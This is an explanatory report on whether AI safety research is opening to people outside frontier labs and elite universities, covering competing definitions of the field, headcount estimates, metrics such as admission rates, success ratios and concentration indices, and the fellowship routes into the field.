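# Is AI safety research becoming more accessible to outsiders, and how can that be measured?

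## The field and its outsiders

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether through their own behaviour or through what people do with them. Twenty years ago the field amounted to a few people at small nonprofits, and now companies, governments and universities fund it. Its best-known employers are the frontier labs, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable general AI models, and its best-known academic groups are at a handful of famous universities. This report is about whether people outside these labs and universities can enter the field, do research and get it noticed, and whether that is becoming easier. The answer depends on how the field is defined, and researchers define it very differently.

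### A narrow field and a broad one

In the narrow sense, AI safety research concerns highly capable systems and the worst things that could go wrong with them. A system might pursue goals its developers never intended, which researchers call misalignment. People might lose the ability to correct it or shut it down, or someone might use it to make a biological weapon. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) sorted 69,290 conference papers using a definition of this kind, drawn from frontier labs' published safety policies and the field's research agendas.

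The broad sense includes almost any work on making AI behave well in use. ETO, the Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University, counts research on getting AI systems to do their intended job with few bad side effects in real-world conditions. That covers alignment as well as robustness (whether a system keeps working when its inputs are noisy, unfamiliar or hostile), explainability and the removal of unwanted bias. ETO's analysts acknowledge that no authoritative definition exists and that theirs is broad by design, but it still excludes some work in the narrow field. They leave out research agendas and are less likely to count public policy work or papers that mainly reframe a problem, which made up a good deal of early writing on alignment.

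The choice of definition greatly affects which papers count as safety. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) had applied a broad definition to papers from many of the same conferences, and Silva compared its labels with the narrow ones. Of 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller called safety, only 27.3% counted as safety under the narrow definition. The narrow labels put another 31.0% in a class for the reliability and explanation of ordinary models, 32.1% in general machine learning and 9.6% in ethics. Both teams used language models to sort the papers, so some of the gap may be error. But the two sets of labels agreed on 81.1% of the ethics papers, which suggests that most of the disagreement is about what safety means.

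Suppose a doctoral student at a small university studies why image-recognition systems misread damaged road signs. Under the broad definition, she is a safety researcher, and her first paper is evidence that outsiders are entering the field. Under Silva's rules, the paper counts as reliability research and she is outside the field, though she would be included if she attacked a large language model instead.

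Silva uses the narrow definition to criticise it, objecting that labs, government institutes and research nonprofits decide which harms count as safety, and that racial discrimination ends up classed as ethics. None of the 2,182 safety papers in Silva's set names Black communities. Silva admits that this is partly a result of the sorting rules, which put most work on social bias under ethics. A better test ignores how the papers were sorted. Of 254 papers with a focus on race, only three describe the racial harm in the vocabulary of safety. So a researcher can be outside the field because of her subject, whoever employs her. She will probably have different colleagues too, since Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of the co-authorship links in their network joined people on the same side of the line between safety and ethics.

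### Where the work happens

According to *AI safety technical research*, a guide by the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, most of the work happens at big AI companies, in academia and at independent nonprofits. Safety teams at the companies work closest to the newest models. Among the nonprofits, METR tests what AI models can do, and Redwood Research studies how to stop a system from causing harm even if it is misaligned. University groups range from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley to single professors with a few students. Many academics also do relevant work, such as interpretability research (finding out what goes on inside a model), without calling it safety.

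Governments have joined in more recently, most visibly through the UK AI Security Institute, which studies and tests advanced models. Fellowships such as MATS pay newcomers to do research under a mentor for a limited time. Some people work alone, on grants or savings, and post their results online.

The field began closer to that last group than to the labs. Roytburg and Miller trace it to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that a superintelligent system could cause human extinction. Early work took place at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a nonprofit founded in 2000), at the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford (founded in 2005) and on a few internet forums. In 2016 researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which described five engineering problems, among them reward hacking (a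 system that finds a way to score well without doing the task). Machine learning researchers could work on such problems with ordinary tools, and the field moved towards them. Anthropic started in 2021 and the UK institute in 2023. By the end of 2024 the Oxford institute had closed and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had moved from technical research to advocacy. In Silva's data, agent foundations, the most mathematical branch, fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025, though the 2020 figure rests on only 34 papers. In 2010 a newcomer needed mathematics and a forum account, whereas most work now requires models to experiment on and computers to run them.

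### How many people

The most detailed public headcount of the field comes from one analyst. For the 2022 edition, the analyst counted about 300 full-time equivalents (FTEs, where two half-time researchers make one) in technical research and 100 in policy, governance and other non-technical work. For the 2025 edition, the counts were about 600 and 500, which raised the total from about 400 to about 1,100.

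Both times, the analyst listed organisations, estimated how many people at each worked on safety, and added up the estimates. In 2022 the analyst read staff pages, asked people at the organisations, counted publication authors and consulted LinkedIn. The estimate of people working on technical safety that year ranged from 99 to 558. In 2025 the analyst found organisations with web searches and an AI research tool, looked at their team pages, LinkedIn profiles and output, and then essentially made an educated guess for each.

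Insiders quickly found both undercounts and overcounts in the list. A member of the Berkeley center said it had about 18 technical staff, while the list had 10. A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, in Cambridge, thought that perhaps a quarter of the 25 FTEs listed there did relevant work. The list also omitted most Chinese groups and most academics who do safety research full time in departments that aren't labeled as doing it.

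The most important omission here is the "Other" row, which was in the 2022 technical table but not the 2025 one. It covered 80 independent researchers, fellows and students who belonged to none of the listed organisations, more than a quarter of the technical total. The 2025 table lists only a couple of individuals by name. The total grew, but it no longer includes most of the people who had come in from outside.

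The growth rate is uncertain too, although the field has clearly grown. The analyst reports 21% a year for technical staff, assuming that every organisation has been its present size since it was founded. That gives Google DeepMind 30 safety researchers in 2010, which is far too many, and overcounting past staff makes growth look slower than it was. On the other hand, the increase from 400 to 1,100 overstates growth, because it comes partly from a longer search that found organisations the first edition had missed.

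80,000 Hours also put the technical field at around 300 people in 2022, but this is a weak check on the analyst's count, which was one of the three inputs to that estimate. Another input started from a database of organisations and gave a mean of 196 FTEs. The third tried to include relevant academic work and gave 580, with a range from 125 to 1,848. Counting academics properly might triple the size of the field, but the range is too wide to be sure.

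Nobody seems to have repeated the exercise for 2026. A fieldbuilder who reviewed the hiring literature that April listed a reasonably reliable current headcount among the things she wished someone would publish. Looser figures exist. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* estimates that "only a few thousand people" focus on the most important challenges from AI, a wider group than safety researchers. Olson (2026) wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* that the people who work on safety at the AI companies might fit on one transatlantic flight.

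Even if 1,100 were exactly right, it would be weak evidence of openness, because a field can grow quickly by hiring from the same few places. Suppose 100 of the 400 people in 2022 were outsiders, and 165 of the 1,100 in 2025 (the outsider counts are invented). The number of outsiders would have risen, but their share would have fallen from 25% to 15%. If applications had also risen tenfold, each applicant's chances would have fallen sharply.

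Other maps of the field can also miss outsiders. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) extends an existing collection of safety papers with work from 35 labs and from individuals cited in earlier publications. A researcher with no listed employer and no earlier citations is included only if the original collection already contained her paper. Roytburg and Miller, for sound statistical reasons, excluded everyone with only one paper from their co-authorship network. This removed nearly four in five of the 20,690 authors they had found, and it leaves out most newcomers because they have only one paper.

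### Who is an outsider

An outsider is a researcher who neither works at a frontier lab nor belongs to an elite university. The analyst must fix the list of elite universities before counting and include it with the result, because someone who chooses the list afterwards can choose one that gives the answer they want.

This definition counts staff at METR or the UK AI Security Institute as outsiders, though few people are closer to the centre of the field. Counting them this way is right for measuring whether labs and rich universities monopolise the work, but misleading for measuring whether newcomers can enter the field. The simplest remedy is to give staff of safety organisations and government institutes their own row.

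Other people are harder to classify. It helps to record whether they were insiders or outsiders when the event being counted happened, and to record their connections separately. Suppose a physics graduate from a little-known university wins a fellowship and spends three months on a project under a Google DeepMind researcher. She is an outsider on the day she is admitted, so her place counts as an outsider's entry, even if the lab hires her a year later. But the topic of her paper, the advice behind it and some of the readers' trust may have come from her mentor, so the paper shows what outsiders can do with a lab's help and little about what they can do without it.

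Former lab employees who now work alone are outsiders, but they entered the field years ago and should not be counted as newcomers. They still have their training, friends in the field and reputations. Their work can show how much research a skilled person can do without a lab's computers and private models.

A student at an obscure university who writes a paper with a famous co-author is still an outsider. Fractional counting divides the credit for a paper among its authors, so she gets half the credit for a two-author paper, which seems fair as a measure of output. Attention is harder to divide. If 300 later papers cite theirs, nobody can tell how many of those readers chose it because of the famous name. The best available check is to look at papers that outsiders wrote without famous co-authors.

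These cases lead to different answers because "accessible" covers three questions. Can outsiders enter the field by getting a first training place, grant, job or paper? Can they get the computing power, models and supervision they need to do the work? Does anyone cite, use or act on their results? Access can improve in one of these senses while it worsens in another. For example, a free model that runs on a cheap computer may let someone do real experiments at home in the same year that a surge in applications halves her chances of a fellowship.

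### Why open the field, and why not

People who want more openness usually begin by arguing that safety claims need outside scrutiny, because a lab reporting on its own product has a financial stake in the result that outsiders don't have. The worry extends to the wider AI safety community, where an ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues described close-knit networks, a heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and a risk that everyone ends up thinking alike. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on that ethnography and proposes a code requiring researchers to share their materials publicly, so that outsiders can check and challenge their claims.

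New people may also bring new methods. In Silva's data, about 1% of safety papers include a study of human participants, compared with 10.5% of ethics papers, and 0.4% include an audit, compared with 4.9%. Part of that difference is reasonable, since a loss of control hasn't happened and so has no victims to interview. But huge numbers of people already use AI systems, and the field would probably benefit from more researchers who know how to study them. The simplest argument for newcomers is that a few thousand people is not many if the problem is as serious as 80,000 Hours believes.

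One argument for limiting entry to the field is that careless newcomers could make things worse. 80,000 Hours warns of a real risk of doing harm, because researchers disagree so deeply that some think others' strategies make catastrophe more likely. But the same disagreement also makes gatekeepers less reliable. When experts regularly consider each other's work useless, a small group that picks the entrants will select for agreement with itself as well as for competence.

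Security is a better reason, but a narrower one. Some experiments need models without their safeguards, and some results would help an attacker, which is hard to reconcile with any rule that researchers must share everything. It is hard to say how much of the field this affects. Control, scheming, dangerous-capability evaluations and biorisk together make up 28 of Silva's 2,182 safety papers. That count could understate the problem, because conference papers include only what people felt free to publish, and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), at 19% of the papers, can also show attackers what to do. Still, security is a reason to restrict particular models and findings, not to turn beginners away from training courses.

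Supervision is scarce regardless of how open people think the field should be. 80,000 Hours blames a shortage of managers for the difficulty of getting jobs in the field. A programme that doubles its intake with the same number of mentors halves the attention each newcomer gets, and some of them will learn little. This is a reason to admit newcomers more slowly, and it weakens if more researchers learn to supervise or if beginners come to need less help.

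## How to measure whether a research field is opening

Suppose a fellowship is the only way into a research field. In its first year, it has 60 places and 600 applicants. Five years later, it has 120 places and 2,400 applicants. Twice as many people now enter the field, but an applicant's chance of getting in has halved, from 10% to 5%. Whether the field has opened depends on whether one measures the number of entrants or each applicant's odds, so a claim that it has opened means little unless the measure is stated.

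### Places, applicants and people who never apply

The number of programme places is the easiest measure to collect, because programmes announce their cohorts. It overstates entry when people take several fellowships in a row, since 120 places might go to only 80 people. It also misleads when a fellowship replaces an easier route, for example if labs that used to hire graduates directly start expecting a fellowship first. Counting each person once, at their first place, grant or job, avoids both problems.

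The admission rate needs the programme's own records:

admission rate = offers ÷ applications

This rate can fall even as applicants' chances improve. Suppose the fellowship splits into four programmes with 30 places each, and the same 600 people apply to all four. The acceptance rate is then 5%, because there are 2,400 applications for 120 places. But if nobody takes two places, one person in five gets in. The number of applications may also rise because they have become easier to write. If the 2,400 applications came from different people, and 1,500 of them had no realistic chance, 13% of the other 900 would get in. To rule out both explanations, a programme has to recognise the same person across applications and score both years' applicants on the same test.

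The rate can also rise because the field has closed. If the fellowship announced that it would consider only graduates of ten universities, applications might drop to 240 and the admission rate would jump to 50%. The people it had excluded would leave no trace in its records. Neither would those who couldn't afford to move, or who had heard that 95% of applicants fail and didn't bother. Including them means starting from everyone who could have applied:

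entry rate = (applicants ÷ eligible people) × (entrants ÷ applicants)

Measuring the first factor requires deciding who is eligible and surveying them, for example recent machine learning graduates. The survey is expensive and the definition of eligibility is a bit arbitrary, but the admission rate alone doesn't show whether a field is welcoming or has discouraged most people from applying.

### Where outsiders drop out

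A funnel is the series of stages from application to offer. To compare how outsiders and insiders do at any stage, the analyst divides one group's success rate by the other's:

success ratio = (outsiders who pass ÷ outsiders who reach the stage) ÷ (insiders who pass ÷ insiders who reach the stage)

A ratio of 1 means that both groups do equally well. Here is one way the invented fellowship's applicants might divide:

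| | First year | Five years later |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders: applicants | 400 | 2,000 |
| Outsiders: places | 20 | 60 |
| Outsiders: admission rate | 5% | 3% |
| Insiders: applicants | 200 | 400 |
| Insiders: places | 40 | 60 |
| Insiders: admission rate | 20% | 15% |
| Difference between the rates | 15 points | 12 points |
| Success ratio | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Outsiders have three times as many places as before, and half of all places instead of a third. The difference between the two groups' admission rates has shrunk, but the ratio has got worse. An outsider used to be a quarter as likely to get in as an insider and is now a fifth as likely. When competition pushes both rates towards zero, the difference between them tends to shrink whatever the selectors do. Ratios, though, can look dramatic when both rates are tiny. If a programme publishes both groups' rates, readers can calculate both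 the difference and the ratio.

The ratio is most useful for showing where outsiders drop out. Suppose that in the later year selectors read the written applications and interview 200 of the 2,000 outsiders (10%) and 120 of the 400 insiders (30%), a ratio of 0.33. They then admit 60 from each group, which is 30% of the outsiders they interviewed and 50% of the insiders, a ratio of 0.60. Multiplying the two gives the overall ratio, 0.20. The written application is the larger obstacle for outsiders, and coaching them for interviews would not remove it. If the programme published only its interview results, it would look much fairer than it is. The 0.60 may also understate outsiders' disadvantage at interview. If the first screening was harsher on outsiders, those who passed it were probably stronger than the insiders who passed, and should have been admitted at a higher rate.

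### Newcomers and how long they stay

Publication records cover people who enter without any programme. The usual measure is:

newcomer share = this year's authors with no earlier paper in the field ÷ all of this year's authors

The data must start well before the period being measured, because everyone looks new in a database's first year. In *Demographic dynamics of the Japanese astronomy and astrophysics publication community during 1996–2025*, Fujiwara (2026) counted authors as new if they had published nothing in the previous five years, and reported the result only from 2001. People returning after a long absence made up only 8.5% of this count. Requiring ten years without a publication instead of five lowered the median share of new authors from 25.8% to 23.6%, so five years seems long enough in astronomy.

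Over those three decades the number of active authors at Japanese institutions more than tripled, from 576 to 1,998, while the share of new or returning authors mostly stayed near a quarter. A field can therefore grow a great deal without its newcomer share rising. The share can also rise without any extra newcomers. If 30 of a field's 100 authors are new and 40 of the established ones stop publishing, the newcomer share rises from 30% to 50%. Fujiwara also found that the proportion of active authors who were first author on any paper that year fell from 35% to 22%. Since a smaller share of authors led a paper, new first authors are worth counting separately.

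Many newcomers to a field have done research before. In *Behind the Paper Explosion*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied computer science papers on arXiv, a free archive where researchers post their work. About two-thirds of the authors who posted in 2025 had first done so after 2021. But of everyone who joined between 2010 and 2024, roughly three-quarters had already published somewhere else. In AI safety, newcomers include a well-known computer vision professor writing her first paper on alignment and a new recruit at a frontier lab. The analyst therefore has to calculate what share of newcomers are outsiders, preferably with a separate count of those who have never published anything.

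It also matters whom newcomers first publish with. *A Population Model for the Academic Ecosystem* (2015) distinguishes "mainstream offspring", whose first papers include an established author, from "immigrants", who start alone or with other newcomers. In computer science, newcomers have become more likely to start with established authors. If the same happened in AI safety, the share of newcomers could rise even as the field became harder to enter without knowing someone already in it.

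Whether they stay is a separate measurement:

retention after k years = entrants from year t who are active in year t + k ÷ all entrants from year t

To measure whether newcomers stay, researchers group people by the year of their first paper and follow each group. *The Effect of Gender in the Publication Patterns in Mathematics* tested whether mathematicians were still publishing five and ten years later. Li and colleagues found that newcomers to computer science who started with an established co-author were 19.2 percentage points more likely to publish again within three years than those who started only with other newcomers, a ratio of 1.37. Those two figures imply return rates of about 71% and 52%. The ratio rose to about 1.5 when the researchers counted only people who published in the third year itself, so the result depends on how staying is defined. The established co-author may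 not be the reason for the gap, since promising students find it easier to attract one.

Recent entrants make retention look worse than it is. In Fujiwara's data, 46% of authors appear in only one year, but some of them first published in 2025 and haven't had time to return. Fujiwara therefore shows departure rates only up to 2020. In AI safety, nobody can yet measure three-year retention for people who entered in 2024 or later, and they may be a large part of the field. Measuring retention by publications would also count an outsider who takes a safety job at a lab and stops publishing as having left the field.

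### Outsiders' share of the papers

Once an analyst has decided who is an outsider, there are two common ways to calculate their share of the field's papers:

full outsider share = papers with at least one outsider among the authors ÷ all papers

fractional outsider share = sum over all papers of (outsider authors ÷ all authors) ÷ number of papers

The share of papers with an outsider author can rise while outsiders' fractional share of authorship falls. For example, a field might publish ten papers a year, four written only by outsiders and six only by insiders, so both measures are 40%. If outsiders later write two papers on their own, insiders write four, and the other four each have one outsider and three insiders, then outsiders appear on 60% of papers, but their fractional share is (2 + 4 × ¼) ÷ 10, or 30%.

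The same thing happens in real data when teams grow. In the study by Li and colleagues, the average computer science author's yearly output rose 53% between 2010–2012 and 2023–2025 under full counting, from 1.54 papers to 2.36, but fell 15% under fractional counting. Universities also change places in the Leiden Ranking, a league table of research, when users switch from one method to the other (*Counting methods introduced into the bibliometric research literature 1970-2018*, 2020).

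*A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (2015) mentions the view that full and fractional counting measure different things, with full counting a measure of participation. That seems right for outsiders. Full counting better shows whether they can take part at all, and fractional counting better shows how much of the work they do. Neither is a good guide to who did what on a particular paper, because both give all its authors equal credit. Under fractional counting, a student who ran every experiment gets a quarter of the credit if three advisers sign the paper. *Field-normalized citation impact indicators and the choice of an appropriate counting method* (2015) accepts that equal division can badly misrepresent individual contributions.

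Both shares depend on which papers count as part of the field. The broad and narrow definitions of AI safety include such different papers that switching definitions between two years could make either share appear to rise or fall. Applying the same rules to papers from every year would prevent this. It would not identify researchers who start describing their existing work as safety because money has become available for it. Reading a sample of earlier papers by researchers new to the field would show how many changed subject and how many only relabeled their work.

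### Concentration

The outsider share treats all insiders as one group. To see whether a few institutions dominate, analysts use the concentration index, also called the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. It is the sum of the squared shares of all the institutions:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

effective number of institutions = 1 ÷ H

Suppose five institutions produce 40, 20, 20, 10 and 10% of the papers in the invented field. Then H = 0.16 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.26, and the effective number is about 3.8, meaning the field is as concentrated as if 3.8 institutions of equal size shared it. Five years later the four largest have 30, 20, 10 and 10%, and thirty small ones have 1% each. H falls to about 0.153 and the effective number rises to 6.5. That is far below the actual number of institutions, 34, because squaring gives small shares very little weight. The thirty small institutions together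 produce 30% of the papers but add only 0.003 to H.

Independent researchers can distort this calculation. If the thirty small "institutions" are thirty people working alone, and the database lists them all as "unaffiliated", an analyst who isn't careful will count them as one institution with 30% of the papers. H is then 0.24 instead of 0.153, and most of the improvement disappears. The index can also fall when no outsiders have joined the field. If the institution with 40% split into two equal halves, H would drop from 0.26 to 0.18, although the same people would be writing the same papers.

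The Gini coefficient measures how unequal the institutions are. It runs from 0, when all produce the same amount, to nearly 1, when one produces everything. *Trends in the production of scientific data analysis resources* gives the formula:

G = Σ (2i − n − 1)xᵢ ÷ (n²μ)

The institutions are ordered from smallest to largest, xᵢ is the output of institution i, n is the number of institutions and μ is their average output. For the invented field, G rises from 0.28 to 0.60, so inequality seems to have more than doubled while concentration fell. G rises because the thirty small institutions came in at the bottom and are much smaller than the four at the top. But if all 34 institutions existed from the start and 29 of them published nothing in the first year, counting those 29 as zeros gives a first-year coefficient of 0.89, and inequality has fallen. The analyst should therefore draw up one list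 of institutions that could have published and use it for every year.

Gini coefficients for small groups are also very uncertain. *The illusion of academic visibility*, which studies how often other scholars cite academic lawyers in a small country, reports a coefficient of 0.807 for one university, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.306 to 0.859. AI safety has few institutions and many are tiny, so a change of a few hundredths from one year to the next probably means nothing.

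### How other fields measure prestige

Researchers who study faculty hiring have the best-developed methods for measuring how far a field favours famous institutions. In *Systematic inequality and hierarchy in faculty hiring networks*, Clauset, Arbesman and Larremore (2015) derived universities' prestige from the hiring histories of about 19,000 academics in computer science, business and history. According to *Clauset study*, a University of Colorado account in CU Connections, a quarter of the universities had trained 71% to 86% of the faculty, depending on the subject. The ten most prestigious universities produced 1.6 to 3 times as many faculty as the next ten.

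The method starts with a network in which each university is a point and each hire is an arrow from the university that trained the person to the one that employs them. A university is prestigious if other prestigious universities hire its graduates. A computer can search for the ranking in which the fewest arrows point upwards. *The Dynamics of Faculty Hiring Networks* (2021) uses the balance of upward and downward hires to measure how steep the ranking is. A value of 0.5 means that people move up as often as down, and 1 means that nobody moves up. Steepness is separate from the Gini coefficient, which would be high if a few huge universities trained most academics, even if all universities hired from one another.

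In *Quantifying hierarchy and dynamics in US faculty hiring and retention* (2022), Wapman, Zhang and colleagues extended the approach to 295,089 academics in 107 fields. They found that 80% of US-trained faculty came from 20.4% of universities, with a Gini coefficient of 0.75. Depending on the field, only 5% to 23% worked at a university more prestigious than the one that trained them. A search for the steepest ranking will find some hierarchy even in random data, so the researchers compared the real networks with randomly rewired ones that kept the number of people each university trained and hired. The real hierarchy was significantly steeper in 94 of the 107 fields.

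They also found that people from universities that train few academics were nearly twice as likely to leave in any given year. As a result, inequality was greater among established faculty than among new hires in every field. A headcount of AI safety staff would also combine the effects of entry and retention, and could make entry look more closed than it is. *Author Correction* (Wapman, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) clarified that a new hire is someone who earned their degree within four years of first appearing as faculty. This rule leaves out people who took a longer route, as many outsiders probably do.

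Growth doesn't necessarily weaken a hierarchy. *Decoding University Hierarchy and Prestige in China through Domestic Ph.D. Hiring Network* (2024) reports that the number of faculty in its data grew from 59 in 1990 to 1,914 in 2017, while the Gini coefficient for the universities that trained them rose from 0.63 in the 1990s to 0.76 in the 2010s.

These studies record where people trained as well as where they work. Most publication data lists only the author's employer at the time of the paper. Suppose twenty outsiders do excellent work and frontier labs hire ten of them. Their next papers count as lab papers, so their success lowers the measured share of outsiders. In academia, later moves also favour the institutions at the top. *Faculty mobility reallocates research capacity within persistent institutional hierarchies* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.75 between universities' success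 in first hiring and their success in later moves. Studies of AI safety could also record each person's last university and first employer in the field, though the field is probably too small for a reliable prestige ranking of its own.

A steep hierarchy might reflect favouritism, or the best students might simply go to the best universities. Clauset told CU Connections that the top ten were not hugely better than the next ten and yet placed far more of their graduates. Miuccio, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Six-fold over-representation of graduates from prestigious universities does not necessitate unmeritocratic selection*, replied that small differences in quality are enough when competition is fierce. In their model each student has a score, and universities hire everyone above a cut-off. The scores follow an exponential curve, with many low values and a long tail of high ones:

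share of a group above the cut-off = e^(−c/m)

where c is the cut-off and m is the group's average score. The further out the cut-off lies, the more the group with the higher average dominates what is left.

The model fits the invented fellowship well. If insiders' average score is 1.86 times that of outsiders, a cut-off that admits 20% of insiders admits 5% of outsiders, as in the first year. If the cut-off rises so that only 15% of insiders pass, 2.9% of outsiders pass, almost exactly as in the later year. The success ratio falls from 0.25 to about 0.20, although the selectors treat everyone the same in both years. A falling ratio is therefore weak evidence of growing bias when competition is also growing.

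The reply has limits, and Miuccio and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown hiring to be fair. They tried their model on 1,871 psychology students, scoring each one by the number of papers they had published and the standing of the journals. They call the students at different universities very similar, but the average score was 11.7 at the ten top-ranked universities and 5.7 at the others. A student's publications also depend on the money and supervision that a rich university provides, so even a fair selection process can pass on earlier advantages.

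### Finding the cause

Separating bias from merit takes an experiment, or something close to one. The most direct is to compare blinded with unblinded selection. The programme gives the same applications to two groups of readers at random and hides names and institutions from one group. Then:

effect of seeing names = (insiders' rate − outsiders' rate, names visible) − (insiders' rate − outsiders' rate, names hidden)

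If the gap is 20 points when reviewers see applicants' names and 10 when they don't, then 10 points come from knowing who the applicants are. Wapman and colleagues cite similar evidence from peer review, where a paper has a better chance if reviewers can see that its author has a prestigious affiliation. The remaining 10 points could come from real differences in skill, from advantages that applicants built up earlier, or from clues that still identify them, such as a project that only one lab could have run.

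A lottery among near-equal applicants can show how a fellowship affects the people it admits, which blinding can't. Comparing fellows with rejected applicants doesn't isolate that effect, because the fellowship picked the people it expected to do well. Suppose it admits its 80 best applicants and fills another 40 places by lottery from the next 120. Only luck separates the 40 winners from the 80 who miss out, so the fellowship probably caused any lasting difference between them. The comparison has to include winners who decline or drop out, or it will be biased in the fellowship's favour. It also needs more people than most programmes have. With groups of 40 and 80, a difference of 15 percentage points in the share who later find a job could easily be chance.

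Programmes that don't select applicants by lottery often have a cut-off, and people just above it should be very similar to people just below. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, 2019) used application scores to compare people who narrowly won or missed R01 grants, a major award from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). In the published version, those who narrowly missed received on average $0.29 million less from the NIH over the next five years than the narrow winners, though the difference disappeared in the following five. Their papers over the ten years nevertheless had substantially more impact.

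Survivorship could explain part of that surprising result. If the weaker applicants who narrowly missed out gave up, the average of those who remained would rise even if rejection helped nobody. Wang checked for this and concluded that it did not explain the whole advantage, but the finding still concerns people who persevered. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* describes another competition in which applicants just above the cutoff later received more than twice as much funding as those just below, partly because rejected applicants stopped applying. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* found that winners of early-career medical grants in the UK later brought in more research income but had no other overall advantage in academic output, although women who won gained in citations and influence. Whether rejection does lasting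 harm therefore depends on the outcome measured and on who can afford to try again. An outsider living on savings probably has fewer chances to reapply than an established medical researcher, so a study of AI safety programmes should follow everyone near the cutoff and count those who leave.

Some changes reach everyone at once, such as a free dataset or a new open-weight model (one that anyone with suitable hardware can download and run). Here researchers compare the years before and after. When the US government made images from its Landsat satellites free in 2008, use of them grew exponentially, according to *Current and near-term advances in Earth observation for ecological applications*. The free data very likely helped, but computers were also getting cheaper, and a simple before-and-after comparison cannot separate the two. A comparison group makes it more convincing:

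effect on outsiders = (outsiders' output after − before) − (insiders' output after − before)

If outsiders go from 20 papers a year to 50 after a new open-weight model comes out, while insiders, who already had good models, go from 40 to 60, the model's estimated effect is 30 − 20 = 10 extra papers a year. This assumes that without the model both groups would have gained the same number of papers, which is more plausible if their yearly gains had been similar for several years beforehand. If a large funder began giving grants to outsiders in the month the model came out, the estimate would wrongly include papers that the grants had paid for.

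## Getting into a training programme

The usual way into AI safety research is to take a free online course, do a part-time project under a supervisor, win a place on a full-time fellowship and then extend it. Some people skip most of these steps. But the fellowships look for applicants who have already done some research, so a newcomer without a research job or a helpful professor usually has to start near the beginning.

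### The usual route

*Programs Directory*, a personal guide to the field, recommends starting with BlueDot Impact, whose online courses last from two hours to more than eight weeks. ARENA is a machine learning engineering course of about five weeks in London, for people who can already code a little. SPAR is remote and part-time, and matches newcomers with mentors who run research projects. AI Safety Camp also offers newcomers a place on a project. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* puts SPAR, ARENA and AI Safety Camp a step below MATS and the labs' own fellowships, though it describes this sorting as partly intuitive.

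MATS advises would-be applicants to try SPAR or ARENA first, and some do. Among fellowship alumni on LinkedIn, 13 had moved directly between SPAR and MATS, nine between AI Safety Camp and MATS, and seven between ARENA and MATS. Adding up the places on every programme would count these people twice.

MATS is the largest of the fellowships. For the cohort that starts in January 2027, it offers 12 weeks in Berkeley or London with a mentor, $6,400 a month, a compute budget, housing, meals and travel. The summer 2026 cohort got $15,000 for 12 weeks, according to MATS, or about $5,400 a month. In its announcement for autumn 2026, MATS reports that over 80% of fellows receive an extension of 6 to 12 months, at $7,680 a month. The hard part is getting into the first 12 weeks, which usually lead to most of a year of paid research.

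The frontier labs also run fellowships. Anthropic's lasts four months and pays $3,850 a week in the United States, according to Business Today's *Anthropic AI Safety Fellowship 2026*. That is more than twice MATS's stipend, although MATS also pays for housing. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026), the first fellows in OpenAI's new programme work from September 2026 to February 2027, in Berkeley or remotely, and must produce substantial work such as a paper or a dataset.

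### What applicants need

Training programmes have few formal entry requirements. According to MATS's *Summer 2025* page, anyone who will be 18 when the programme starts can apply, even without experience in AI safety. OpenAI does not require particular academic credentials. Larkin (2026), in *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map*, lists programmes for people outside the usual hiring channels and finds that most clearly do not require a PhD or machine learning publications.

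In practice, applicants also need some tangible research output, according to *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, Cognitive Revolution's interview with MATS's co-executive director Ryan Kidd. A blog post or an open-source project can count, so people can meet this requirement without a university, but they have to find time for unpaid research first. They also need someone to vouch for them. OpenAI requires letters of reference, and MATS lets applicants list up to two referees. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025), a student reports having two referees, a professor who had co-written a conference paper with the student and a manager from a red-teaming internship at an insurance company. Neither worked at a frontier lab, but many people who are new to research have no similar contacts.

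Some people who could do the work never apply. According to *tilmanr's shortform*, a post by a fieldbuilder who helped organise the first fellowship at Pivotal, a programme in London, they don't want to move, can't take on full-time work, worry about money, or assume that the programme is meant for somebody else. The fieldbuilder concludes that the field needs new kinds of programme as well as bigger ones, but bases this on conversations with possible recruits and concedes that nobody knows how many people the field loses this way. Another objection in the same discussion is that more training places are of little use if graduates can't find paid work. That is a good reason to watch the job market, but the existing programmes are still hard to get into for someone who can't leave a job for 12 weeks.

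SPAR is easier to fit around a job, and it is larger. It accepted about 300 people in one round in 2025, roughly three times as many as a MATS cohort, which is possible partly because it pays no stipend. Applicants can try for several projects at once. SPAR's *Advice for applying* reports that in autumn 2025, 13% of people who applied to one or two projects got a place, compared with 20% for three to five projects and 33% for six to ten. Someone who applied to eight projects and had a 5% chance at each would have about a 34% chance overall, so most of the gain could come from applying more times. It could also arise because the keenest people are better prepared and apply to more projects.

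The choice of project also affects an applicant's chances. The most popular project had 249 applications and the least popular had five. An outsider who knows this can apply where there is less competition, which is one reason for SPAR to publish such figures. SPAR also tells rejected applicants that the difference between them and those accepted can be small.

### Have places kept up with applications?

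By far the most detailed public evidence is a set of 31 short analyses that MATS published in May 2026, covering its selection process across five cohorts (MATS, 2026). The analyses list no author, and an AI agent probably did some of the work, because the technical notes mention a file of the kind that gives instructions to Anthropic's coding assistant. The written summaries sometimes contradict the tables beside them, in which case the tables are more reliable.

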